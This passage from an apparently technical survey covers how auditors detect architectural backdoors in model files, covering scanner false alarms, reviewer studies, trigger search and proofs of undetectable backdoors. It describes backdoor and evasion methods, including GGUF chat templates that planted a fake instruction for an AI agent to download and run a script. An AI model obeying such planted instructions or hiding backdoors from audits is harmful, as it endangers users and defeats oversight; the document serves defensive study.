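after     stored c = 6                          y = x*c
```

If constant folding replaces 2 × 3 with 6, a graph diff would show a missing multiplication and a new constant. The auditor could clear the alarm by checking that the new constant equals 2 × 3, which would also catch an edit that stored 7 instead. Folding can remove most of a small graph. In an NVIDIA demonstration, it reduced a graph from eight nodes to one.

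Other routine changes can set off different checks:

| Ordinary change | Effect on the graph | Checks it could set off |
|---|---|---|
| Operator fusion | One node replaces several, often with new weights | Structural hash; graph diff; operator list, if the new node uses a custom operator |
| Constant folding | Stored numbers replace nodes | Structural hash; graph diff |
| Quantisation | Extra nodes round and rescale numbers | Structural hash; graph diff; strict equivalence check; check for leaks between users |
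| New exporter version | Different operators express the same layer | Structural hash; graph diff |
| Built-in pre- or post-processing | Extra nodes prepare the input or filter the results | Structural hash; graph diff; operator list; search for conditional paths |

These pairings follow from how the checks work. There seem to be no measurements of how often each change sets off each check.

Fusion and folding mainly cause false alarms when an auditor compares two graphs, but post-processing can also cause them when a scanner has no reference graph. An object detector, for instance, usually proposes many overlapping boxes around each object, then compares their scores with a threshold and discards the weaker ones. A backdoor's trigger check may also compare a value with a threshold and change the output depending on the result. JFrog's description of ONNX backdoors includes conditional execution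 paths, so a scanner built on that description would have to distinguish trigger checks from legitimate post-processing.

An alarm can also correctly identify behaviour in the graph without being evidence of an attack, as with the leaks that Küchler and colleagues traced to dynamic quantisation.

### An optimiser that added nodes and changed outputs

If an optimiser works correctly, equivalence checking can clear many harmless differences at once, but bugs in an optimiser can produce graphs that behave differently from the original. In *DiTOX*, first released as OODTE, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) looked for such bugs in the ONNX Optimizer, which is part of the official ONNX project. The optimiser has 47 passes, each of which makes one kind of change. By default it runs only the passes that fuse or eliminate nodes.

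Louloudakis and Rajan optimised 130 models from the ONNX Model Hub and ran the original and optimised versions on the same inputs, which were 5,500 photographs for the image models. If the outputs differed or the optimiser failed, the researchers applied the passes one at a time until they found the one responsible.

With the default settings, 12 of the 130 models (9.2%) either crashed the optimiser or came out of it invalid. After optimisation, 28 of the 93 image classifiers ranked their likely labels differently, and 5 of the 30 object detection models gave different results. The optimiser left most of the seven text models almost unchanged, and only GPT-2's output differed, by less than 0.001%.

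Most of the differences in the classifiers were tiny. The study counted any change of order among the top ten labels, but a classifier's first choice never changed. Several models had a reported difference of 0.02%, which would be about one photograph in 5,500, while a version of ResNet50 had a difference of 13%. The object detector YOLOv3 kept the same labels but drew some boxes in different places, with an average overlap of only about 85% between the old and new boxes.

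The researchers found 15 bugs, 14 of them new, and traced the label changes to two of them. One silently upgraded the file's ONNX format from version 3 to version 4. Models using operator-set versions 7 to 9, about 41% of the hub, were at risk. An auditor comparing the files would find a new version number that the developer hadn't asked for.

The other bug is harder to distinguish from tampering. The pass that should merge batch normalisation into a convolution sometimes replaced the normalisation with several nodes that computed its formula step by step. In EfficientNet-Lite4, an image classifier, this left extra arithmetic in the graph and slightly changed the ranking of labels. An auditor would see unexplained nodes and altered outputs, just as if somebody had inserted logic. An equivalence check might detect the difference, but it couldn't show whether an attacker or a bug caused it.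 Running the same pass on the reference graph should reproduce the extra nodes and provide an innocent explanation.

The failure rates may not apply to newer files, because the hub's models used operator-set version 12 or lower. Louloudakis and Rajan also tested only a few text models and did not test how the order of the passes affects the result.

### Models flagged as architectural backdoors

Protect AI's scanner has flagged a number of public ONNX models under its parallel-path rule for architectural backdoors. Nobody is known to have publicly confirmed any of these flags or proved one false, though some have plausible innocent explanations.

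A member of Minish Lab, which developed potion-base-8M, has publicly disputed Protect AI's warning about the file for this small model, which turns text into lists of numbers. A user named hugging-joe asked about the warning on Hugging Face, in *security warning on model.onnx*. The Minish Lab member replied that they believed it was a false positive linked to the code that converts the model to ONNX, and wrote that the code had no suspicious branches. They suggested that the scanner had reacted to an "unconventional forward pass", meaning an unusual calculation from input to output, which they attributed to the "static nature" of the models. A static text model gives each word or piece of a word the same numbers regardless of the surrounding words. It needs very little computation, so its graph would look quite unlike that of an ordinary language model.

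This explanation is plausible, and others can test it by using the published code to export the model again and comparing the graphs. Nobody in the discussion did so, and reading the code alone can't rule out a later edit to the file. Protect AI did not reply in the discussion, which Minish Lab closed, so the alarm remains disputed but not proven false.

Several other flagged files seem to be game-playing agents. Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* show the verdict "Suspicious" from scans on 17 and 18 October 2024. The prefix "ppo" probably stands for proximal policy optimisation, a common method of training agents by trial and error. `SoccerTwos.onnx`, the flagged file that Childress and colleagues discuss, also appears to be a game agent.

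When similar agents from different accounts get the same flag, shared training or export software is a more likely cause than separate attackers. The software might write a harmless structure that looks like a parallel path. Some game agents, for example, take a second input that lists the allowed moves and use it near the output. Nobody has shown that this caused the flags. A compromised exporter would also leave the same structure in every file, so the similarity doesn't show that the models are safe.

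The rule also applies to models from large companies. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* shows the same verdict for an NVIDIA model scanned on 27 July 2026, but doesn't explain it. NVIDIA seems unlikely to have planted a backdoor, but its reputation doesn't rule out a compromised tool or account.

The labels can be inconsistent. On 17 October 2024, Protect AI's page for *uwg / upscaler* had the heading "Safe", although the backdoor rule's result on the same page was "Suspicious". By 23 December, the heading on Protect AI's page for the repository was also "Suspicious". Counting flagged models by heading would therefore give a different total from counting them by individual rule. If *uwg / upscaler* enlarges images, as its name suggests, it may have an innocent parallel path. Many such networks enlarge the original picture by a simple method and add the missing detail to it, so the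 picture takes a short route to the output.

Neither company seems to have replied publicly about any of these models. Protect AI justifies its strict policy on files that can run code by pointing out that attackers can disguise harmful code. This reasoning makes more sense for code than for graph structure, because a file that can run any command is a risk in itself, whereas a parallel path is harmful only if it contains a harmful calculation.

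Palo Alto Networks asks providers of flagged models to describe in their release notes how they corrected the problem. The developers of a harmless model would have nothing to correct, and the advice includes no way to challenge the finding. In April 2025, Protect AI promised "significant enhancements" in reducing false alarms and missed threats, but gave no figures for either. No company or research group seems to have published a false positive rate for detecting architectural backdoors in graph files.

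### False positive rates of pickle scanners

Researchers have measured false alarms for a different problem, that of detecting malicious code in pickle files. Two 2026 studies tested several of the same tools. Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious files from an earlier study. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used almost all of those files and added hundreds of recent ones, for a total of 959 harmless and 92 malicious.

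| Tool | Harmless files flagged by Ali and Case's count | Harmless files flagged by Qin and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 28.7% |
| ModelAudit | 91 of 252 (36.1%) | Not tested |
| Fickling | 252 of 252 (100%) | 99.5% |
| Ali and Case's detector | 0 of 252 | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | 0.7% |

ModelScan and PickleScan flagged the same 16 files in Ali and Case's test. ModelScan flagged them because they used `getattr`, a standard Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Attackers use it, but many ordinary models need it to load. Agreement between two scanners is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious if both rely on similar lists of suspicious functions. ModelAudit raised false alarms for other reasons. For example, it mistook harmless collections of weights for a known vulnerability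 and some parameter names for dangerous functions.

PickleScan's two false-alarm rates are far apart. Qin and colleagues' figures imply that it flagged roughly 95 of the harmless files from the earlier collection, while Ali and Case counted 16 in nearly the same set. The two teams may have used different versions of the tool, or they may have counted alarms differently, since PickleScan also reports imports it doesn't recognise. A published rate means little unless the testers state clearly which outputs they counted.

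ModelScan's 4.9% excludes unfinished scans, as did its perfect score in Lan and colleagues' test. It completed only 79.3% of its scans in Qin and colleagues' test. A tool can also avoid false alarms by missing attacks. Ali and Case's detector raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Most of the missed files did nothing harmful while the detector monitored them, and some couldn't run properly.

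DITTO reduces false alarms by examining how a file uses a suspicious function. It follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, keeps the steps connected with each suspicious function, and uses a language model to assess whether those steps look like normal loading. When an object-detection model used `getattr` to fetch part of its own detector, DITTO classified the file as harmless, while the three older scanners in the study flagged it. DITTO found all 92 malicious files and raised an average of seven false alarms per run. When the researchers gave the language model every step instead of only the relevant ones, false alarms rose to 50.

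DITTO's accuracy depended heavily on which language model it used. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its usual model, it raised seven false alarms. With GPT-4.1-nano it raised three, but missed 24 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors of either kind. Qin and colleagues examined 20 false alarms from three runs with DeepSeek. In seven of them, the model's output described the file's behaviour as harmless but still labelled the file malicious.

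None of these percentages applies to architectural backdoors, because pickle scanners check for functions that could run commands, while graph scanners have to assess arithmetic operations. Many false alarms may still have a similar cause, since parallel paths in graphs, like `getattr` in pickle files, appear in both harmless and malicious files.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

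A tool can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. This happens when the base rate, the share of all examined files that are malicious, is very low. Qin and colleagues found a clear case on Hugging Face. Among 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories, the site's scan had labelled 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour in any of them. The label covered only 0.24% of the files, yet every use of it was a false alarm. (Another 2,998 files had the milder label "caution".)

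A larger scan lets us estimate the effect with a known number of malicious files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, all containing GGUF files, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files.

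Suppose a scanner detected all five malicious repositories and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones:

```
harmless repositories     226,310 - 5       = 226,305
false alarms              226,305 * 0.01    = 2,263
all alarms                2,263 + 5         = 2,268
share that are real       5 / 2,268         = 0.22%
```

If checking an alarm took half an hour, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 28 weeks to get through them all, and would find five malicious repositories. A lower false positive rate helps, but it has to be extremely low before most alarms are real:

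| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.22% |
| 0.7% | 1,584 | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.0022% | 5 | 50% |

The second row uses DITTO's rate for pickle files to show what a rate that low would mean at this scale. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless repository in 45,000.

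In the five repositories, the attackers had altered the chat template, a small program in the GGUF file that arranges the conversation into the model's input text. In one group of models, the template included an instruction to begin each answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted a Windows trojan from the end of the same file, which the loading software does not read. In another group, a trigger phrase caused the template to insert a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. An audit for inserted operations would have missed the altered templates and the trojan, because GGUF files hold no graph of operations.

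Five malicious repositories is also a minimum, because the scan could have missed other kinds of attack. In the laboratory, Düzgün demonstrated two other places to hide an attack in a GGUF file. But even if there were 50 malicious repositories and a scanner with a 1% false positive rate caught every one, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Nobody knows how many public ONNX files have architectural backdoors, so the same calculation can't be done for them with real figures.

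The base rate can be much higher when an auditor has reason to suspect particular files, such as copies from a server that an attacker has broken into. If 100 of 10,000 such files were malicious, a scanner that found them all and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 99 false alarms, so about half of its alarms would be real.

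## Deciding whether a flagged subgraph is malicious

When a tool flags a subgraph, a reviewer has to work out what it computes, whether the model's stated design explains it, and whether any input makes it change the model's output.

Suppose a scanner flags a few nodes in an image classifier for a security camera. The nodes calculate the picture's average brightness and, if it is below 0.02, replace all the classifier's scores with zeros. This could be a check for a covered lens, in which case the developers' documentation should mention it. If the nodes averaged only nine pixels in one corner, a covered lens would be a poor explanation. If they checked for a brightness below −1, no picture could meet the condition, so the nodes would be harmless.

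Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, suggest looking first at the values an attacker can interpret without knowing the model's weights, because a backdoor that works whatever the weights has to read such values. Usually only the raw input, the output and the results of layers with fixed weights qualify, so a reviewer can trace these few values and check that nothing interferes with them. This check is less reliable if the attacker edited a trained model, because the attacker then knew the weights and could have used values from anywhere in the network.

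Langford and colleagues also recommend examining the compiled graph after all optimisations, because separate paths are easier to see there than in most other forms of the model. They warn that harmless graphs can look suspicious, such as part of the object detector YOLOv5. The popular graph-drawing program torchviz shows only the parts of a network that have trainable weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors.

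### How well people recognise backdoors

Langford and colleagues tested 11 people from a university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. In the first part of the study, participants saw the Python code for two models, had a minute to read each, and said which they preferred. Nobody had told them about backdoors. They preferred the backdoored model in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one. They mostly cited simplicity, coding style and familiarity, and the few who noticed the backdoor's code dismissed it.

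In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do and warned that the models might contain them. Participants then had two minutes to search each model they reviewed:

| Model with a backdoor | Reviews | Backdoor identified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
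| Total | 30 | 11 |

In this study, reviewers noticed an injected subgraph in 11 of 30 reviews (37%), and most of the participants were students. Childress and colleagues take their 37% from this result but describe it as the share of professional reviewers who noticed one. The study's paper is inconsistent about the count. It prints a total of 10, although its rows add up to 11, and elsewhere gives the result as 10 of 55 cases, which include 25 reviews of models with no backdoor.

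Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal because the sample was small. Eight of the 11 successes came from two models, so the success rate probably depends heavily on how the attacker writes the backdoor. Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. In 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models, they suspected something harmless. They most often suspected standard code that downloads trained weights, followed by code that rescales images using fixed numbers.

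Reviewers in a later study did worse despite having more time. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested 14 practitioners (a master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry). Each received a clean and an altered version of the code for Qwen3-VL and BLIP, two models that process images and text. The backdoor made up 1 to 1.5% of each altered file.

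During the first 15 minutes, when participants did not know there might be a backdoor, none raised a security concern. Eight preferred the altered version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the altered version of BLIP. The researchers then described the kind of backdoor to look for and gave participants five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several participants marked harmless parts as suspicious. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant files.

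Participants in both studies read source code, and graph files could be easier or harder to review. The backdoor in SwinTransformer used letters from other alphabets that look like an "x", so several variables appeared to be the same one. An exported graph would show how the values were really connected. But a graph may have thousands of nodes and none of the comments or function names that help people understand code. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of people reading graph files.

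### Language models as reviewers

Langford and colleagues also gave the code of their six backdoored models to two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, on 21 January 2024. For each model, they asked whether anything was suspicious and whether the chatbot could identify a backdoor. They then gave a definition and an example of an architectural backdoor and asked whether anything in the code could be one.

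Bard identified three of the six backdoors with each of the first two questions and two with the third, so the definition and example did not help. GPT-3.5 noticed only one, which used lookalike letters, and suggested it might be a typo. When asked whether anything was suspicious in a clean version of the image classifier ResNet, Bard named five harmless components and GPT-3.5 named six.

One chatbot's answers about six models are too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that language models outperform humans at this task. Both chatbots are also long out of date, and there seem to be no published results for current language models reviewing model graphs for architectural backdoors.

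A more recent test used ordinary compiled programs. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents look for backdoors without the source code, using reverse-engineering tools such as Ghidra. The testers added the backdoors to real network software, such as web servers. To pass, an agent has to say where the backdoor is.

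In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the most backdoors, at 49% each, but Gemini also raised false alarms on 17% of the tests with clean code. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46% with no false alarms, which would make it more useful to a reviewer with many harmless files to check. These models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Model graphs might be easier for an agent to check than machine code because every node has a named operation, but this is untested.

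### Detecting a trigger while the model runs

Because the reviewers in their study did so badly, Briglia and colleagues built a detector that monitors the model's internal states. Their backdoor checks the text for a trigger and, if it is present, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at one layer to push the model towards the attacker's goal. In Qwen3-VL the goal was to make the model refuse ordinary questions about images, and in BLIP it was to change whether searches returned pictures of men or women.

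The detector measures how much the internal state changes from each layer to the next. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Here is an invented example with two numbers per layer:

```
state at layer 1                    (4, 3)
normal state at layer 2             (3, 4)     similarity 0.96
backdoor adds (-3, 3) at layer 2    (0, 7)     similarity 0.60
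```

A program called an isolation forest learns what these similarities usually look like on clean inputs and flags inputs that produce unusual ones. It needs no examples of the backdoor in action. It used 12 similarities per input for BLIP and 108 for Qwen3-VL, three for each of 36 steps between layers.

| Model and task | Triggered inputs caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, image search | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 9.93% |
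| Qwen3-VL, refusing questions | 500 of 500 (100%) | 2.6% |

These false positive rates are per input, whereas the rates for file scanners are per file. In 10,000 ordinary searches, a service would get about 993 false alerts at BLIP's rate and 260 at Qwen3-VL's, so a single alert is weak evidence.

Briglia and colleagues likewise say an alert doesn't prove the model has a backdoor, but it does give the reviewer an input to investigate. They checked which word contributed most to each alert. For Qwen3-VL, this was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing the word cleared the alert in 491. For BLIP, they identified the word with the trigger in 1,410 of 1,500 cases, and removing or correcting it cleared 1,318 alerts. A reviewer who recovers a trigger this way can test whether it activates the flagged subgraph.

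The detector works only if someone submits the trigger while the detector is running. Briglia and colleagues also caution that they calibrated it for their own backdoor, which acts at a single layer. An attacker who knew about the detector could spread smaller changes over several layers or design the change to keep the similarities normal.

### Searching for a trigger

The strongest evidence that a subgraph is harmful is an input that makes it change the output in a way that can't be explained by the design. The reviewer can run this input through the original file and a copy with the subgraph disabled. If only the original produces the unexplained output, the subgraph causes it.

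Good test results are almost no evidence that a subgraph is safe, because ordinary test data will rarely contain an input that triggers a backdoor. Langford and colleagues added backdoors to an image classifier that was 92.96% accurate, without changing its weights. Eight of the nine altered versions scored between 92.96% and 93.06% on normal images, and the other scored 90.76%.

The reviewer can sometimes read the trigger from the graph. If the nodes compare the words of a request with stored numbers, those numbers may identify the trigger words. Reading the trigger is much harder if the condition depends on values that have passed through many layers of the network. In that case, the reviewer can use trigger inversion, in which software works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that causes it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final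 report of the TrojAI programme, describes this as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, although it needs a lot of computation.

Most work on trigger search concerns backdoors learned during training, and some methods depend on features that inserted logic may not have. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies partly on two such features. Models with learned backdoors tend to reveal some of the data used to train the backdoor, including the trigger. They also often respond to incomplete triggers, so a model trained to react to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars might react to the first few letters. An attacker who edits only the graph needs no such training data, and the added nodes can require an exact match, in which case a nearly correct guess would produce no response.

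Even learned triggers can be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's backdoor would show up in freely generated text. The backdoor's trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, searched for triggers that made language models answer harmful requests. They assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor was meant to do. Two methods that repeatedly adjusted a prompt to get the harmful behaviour found other phrases that worked, but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each word disrupted the parts of the model responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

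Finding an input that makes the model misbehave doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops by learning misleading shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. If the input still causes the same behaviour with the flagged subgraph disabled, the weakness is probably elsewhere in the model.

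Failing to find a trigger does not prove that the flagged subgraph is harmless. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion possible sequences, and trying a thousand every second would take almost 4,000 years. To rule out a trigger, the reviewer would need to prove from the graph itself that none exists.

### Removing the subgraph and testing again

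To test a model without the flagged subgraph, a reviewer usually can't just delete the nodes, because later nodes may need their results. The reviewer can instead replace the subgraph's result with a value that has no effect. If the main path adds the result to its own value, the replacement is 0, and if it multiplies by the result, the replacement is 1:

```
original    y = r + t     with the subgraph disabled    y = r + 0
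original    y = r * g     with the subgraph disabled    y = r * 1
```

The reviewer then repeats the ordinary tests and tries any known trigger again:

| Result with the subgraph disabled | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The trigger stops working and ordinary results stay the same | The subgraph carried the backdoor |
| The trigger still works | The cause is elsewhere, or part of the backdoor remains |
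| Ordinary results change | The model depends on the subgraph, which could still be malicious |
| Ordinary results stay the same, but no trigger is known | The tests didn't need the subgraph; it could be a backdoor or a rarely used feature |

A drop in accuracy when the subgraph is disabled doesn't prove that it belongs in the model, because an attacker could have inserted it before training. According to Langford and colleagues, the backdoor that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built slightly affected normal inputs too, and the network learned to allow for this during training. Disabling such a backdoor could therefore make the model less accurate. Legitimate logic can also be removed without lowering measured accuracy. For example, removing the camera's check for a covered lens could leave every result on well-lit test images unchanged.

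The TrojAI programme combined the two kinds of test in a score called fidelity. It multiplies the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate by the share of normal accuracy that remains:

```
fidelity = (success before - success after) / success before
           * (accuracy after / accuracy before)
```

A repair that cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% but also cut accuracy from 90% to 81% would have a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A perfect repair would normally score 1. The best of seven entries in a table of language-model results in the programme's final report scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

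Their results are mainly about backdoors in the weights, which can be spread through the whole network. Inserted logic should be easier to remove if the reviewer can identify all of it. Childress and colleagues write that removing selected parts of a network can disable a simple, single-path backdoor, but that more complicated or distributed ones can survive.

The part that recognises a trigger may not control the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It reports that some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain others could prevent it. These backdoors were learned, but a graph reviewer could likewise disable the nodes that respond to a trigger and assume, without checking, that the output has changed.

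If the reviewer can't isolate the suspicious logic, Langford and colleagues suggest adding a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the input, so the attacker's trigger may no longer match the pattern the backdoor checks for. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors and slightly reduced accuracy. However, the inserted logic stays in the file, and some other input could still activate it.

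## How detectors are evaded and what a file audit cannot see

An attacker who knows how an auditor checks files can try to make a file that passes the checks. Nobody seems to have measured and published how well scanners for model graphs detect such files. The closest evidence comes from tests of detectors for compiled programs, in which researchers altered programs to mislead the detectors.

### Similarity and malware detectors under attack

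In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six neural networks that judge whether two pieces of machine code are similar. From 620 programs they made 9,565 altered versions that behaved like the originals. An attacker can try to make such a network miss a real match or report a false one. False matches are harder to cause because the attacker has to steer the network towards a particular wrong answer. The researchers still caused them in up to 100% of attempts, adding an average of only 14.75 instructions.

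That is the attacker's best result. The networks had different weaknesses. BinShot, which ignores the control flow graph, was more sensitive to changes in the order of code blocks than Gemini and Genius, which use the graph. The tests assumed an attacker who could submit programs and see the network's answers but not its inner workings, like someone uploading files to a public scanning site.

In Fan and colleagues' tests, HermesSim was almost perfect on programs that had gone through obfuscation tools, but nobody had tailored those tools to fool HermesSim. It also wasn't among the six networks that Uhm and colleagues attacked, so its resistance to a deliberate attack remains unclear.

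The same caution applies to a low figure in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), where 3.32% of attacks succeeded against the best defence, PAD-SMA, in the more cautious of its two configurations. PAD-SMA combines a malware classifier with a second detector that looks for attempts to mislead the classifier, but the attackers in this test did not know about the second detector. According to the study, resisting such attackers doesn't guarantee resistance to those who adapt.

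A detector can also look robust because it flags nearly everything. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Windows malware detectors, generally avoids this by setting each detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless programs. It then measures how accuracy falls as the attacker makes larger changes, and summarises the curve in one number.

If an attacker causes a similarity network to make errors, the effect on a graph audit depends on how the auditor uses the network. If the auditor uses it to search for known malicious subgraphs, a missed match could hide a backdoor. If the auditor uses it only to pair nodes before an exact comparison, errors mostly create extra work, because missed matches leave harmless nodes unpaired and false matches pair parts that turn out to differ. The inserted nodes would still produce a difference somewhere in the comparison's results.

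### How freely an attacker can change a program or a graph

Malware authors have to keep their programs working when they alter them, and a single wrong bit can crash a program. Changing a finished program without its source code also takes a lot of analysis. When Uhm and colleagues applied one full set of changes, their software failed to finish within two hours on 23 of the 620 programs, although a determined attacker could wait longer. A robustness test has to check that the altered programs still run, or it will count broken malware as a successful attack.

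A similar limit applies to model graphs, but it is probably looser. The graph has to be valid, with arrays of the right sizes reaching each node, and the model has to do its ordinary job well enough to avoid suspicion. But small numerical errors often go unnoticed. For instance, the ONNX Optimizer bugs that Louloudakis and Rajan found never changed a classifier's first choice. The attacker can also edit the nodes directly, without first analysing machine code. There seem to be no measurements of how much of a graph an attacker can change before the model stops being useful.

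In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same output for every input. Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change the new network's weights, so a user can't count on further training to remove a backdoor. But weights that never move during training would be a strong warning sign, and a comparison with the original graph would show the new structure.

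### Inserted logic that looks ordinary

Researchers have published ways to make inserted logic resemble ordinary model operations. Childress and colleagues describe backdoors that share layers with the normal computation instead of taking a separate path.

Such logic is a serious problem for pattern rules because operator lists and searches for parallel paths can both miss it. A broader rule might catch it but would also flag more harmless models.

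A complete graph diff against a reference lists every added node, even one that looks ordinary. If the reference came from a different exporter, though, a tired reviewer could easily attribute an inserted node to the exporter.

### Backdoors outside the graph

Even a complete comparison of two graphs can't reveal a backdoor that is somewhere else.

A backdoor can be in the weights alone, so the clean and altered graphs can be identical. Comparing the weights as well would reveal the change, but only if the auditor has a trusted copy of them.

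In the ImpNet attack, a compiler inserts the backdoor after the developers have finished the model. Accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change, and finding the trigger requires reverse-engineering the compiled code.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) showed that a compromised runtime extension can change a model's behaviour even if the model file is clean.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the hardware, so the file holds only part of it.

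**Differences between machines.** In *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by the security company CertiK, the same weights could run a command on an Apple computer but stayed harmless on an NVIDIA chip. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that one greeting opened the Calculator app on a MacBook but got a polite reply on the NVIDIA server, because the two systems handle extremely small numbers differently. CertiK therefore advises auditing a model where it will run.

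### Two proofs about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some models can contain backdoors that even a highly skilled auditor with the complete file could not reliably find, if certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are true.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. In the paper, the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can tell the model from an honestly trained one. A method is efficient, roughly, if the work it requires doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

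They give separate proofs for an examiner who can only submit inputs and for one who can read the whole model:

| | Examiner sees only outputs | Examiner sees the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a signature check to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
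| Would a graph diff show it? | Yes, with a clean reference | No |

One-way functions are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. In the first proof, the backdoor responds only to an input that contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Without that key, an examiner has no efficient way to find even one input on which the original and altered models give different answers, even with a full description of the altered model. Ordinary testing and trigger search would therefore both fail.

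The signature check is still in the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone reading the network. A structural audit against a clean reference would show the added operations. The reviewer would then have to work out from the graph what they do, because no search could produce a trigger. A reviewer who refused to call a subgraph malicious without a working trigger would wrongly clear this one. If an attacker used the backdoor and the service kept the input, that input could demonstrate the harm, but it wouldn't help anyone produce other triggers.

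The second proof is stronger in one way, because it holds even when the examiner can see the architecture, the weights and the training data. But it covers far fewer models. In these models, the first-layer weights are random numbers that training doesn't change, and only the next layer learns from data. The attacker follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would mean solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other type, it would mean finding a group of fully connected points hidden among a large number of randomly connected ones.

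The attacker adds no operations to create this second backdoor, so it is not inserted logic. Comparing weights would not help either, since two honest training runs with different random numbers also produce different weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed method. Producing that proof would take considerably more work than the training.

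The paper also describes weaknesses in the second backdoor. Anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can work out the secret change and apply it to other inputs. Developers usually train all of a network's layers, and it is not known whether this backdoor could be made to survive further training.

The two proofs show that an auditor cannot always certify a file as free of every kind of backdoor, however closely they examine it, but neither shows that an attacker can add operations to a graph and hide them from a comparison with a clean reference.

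### Deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the second kind of result to networks with many layers. It also reports a flaw in the earlier lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful misleading inputs than the key provides, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no real advantage.

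Their own backdoor instead lets the trainer change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output. The proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that reduces the number of values, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. It also requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Only the random numbers in the first layer differ from those of an honestly trained model, so the graph is again the same.

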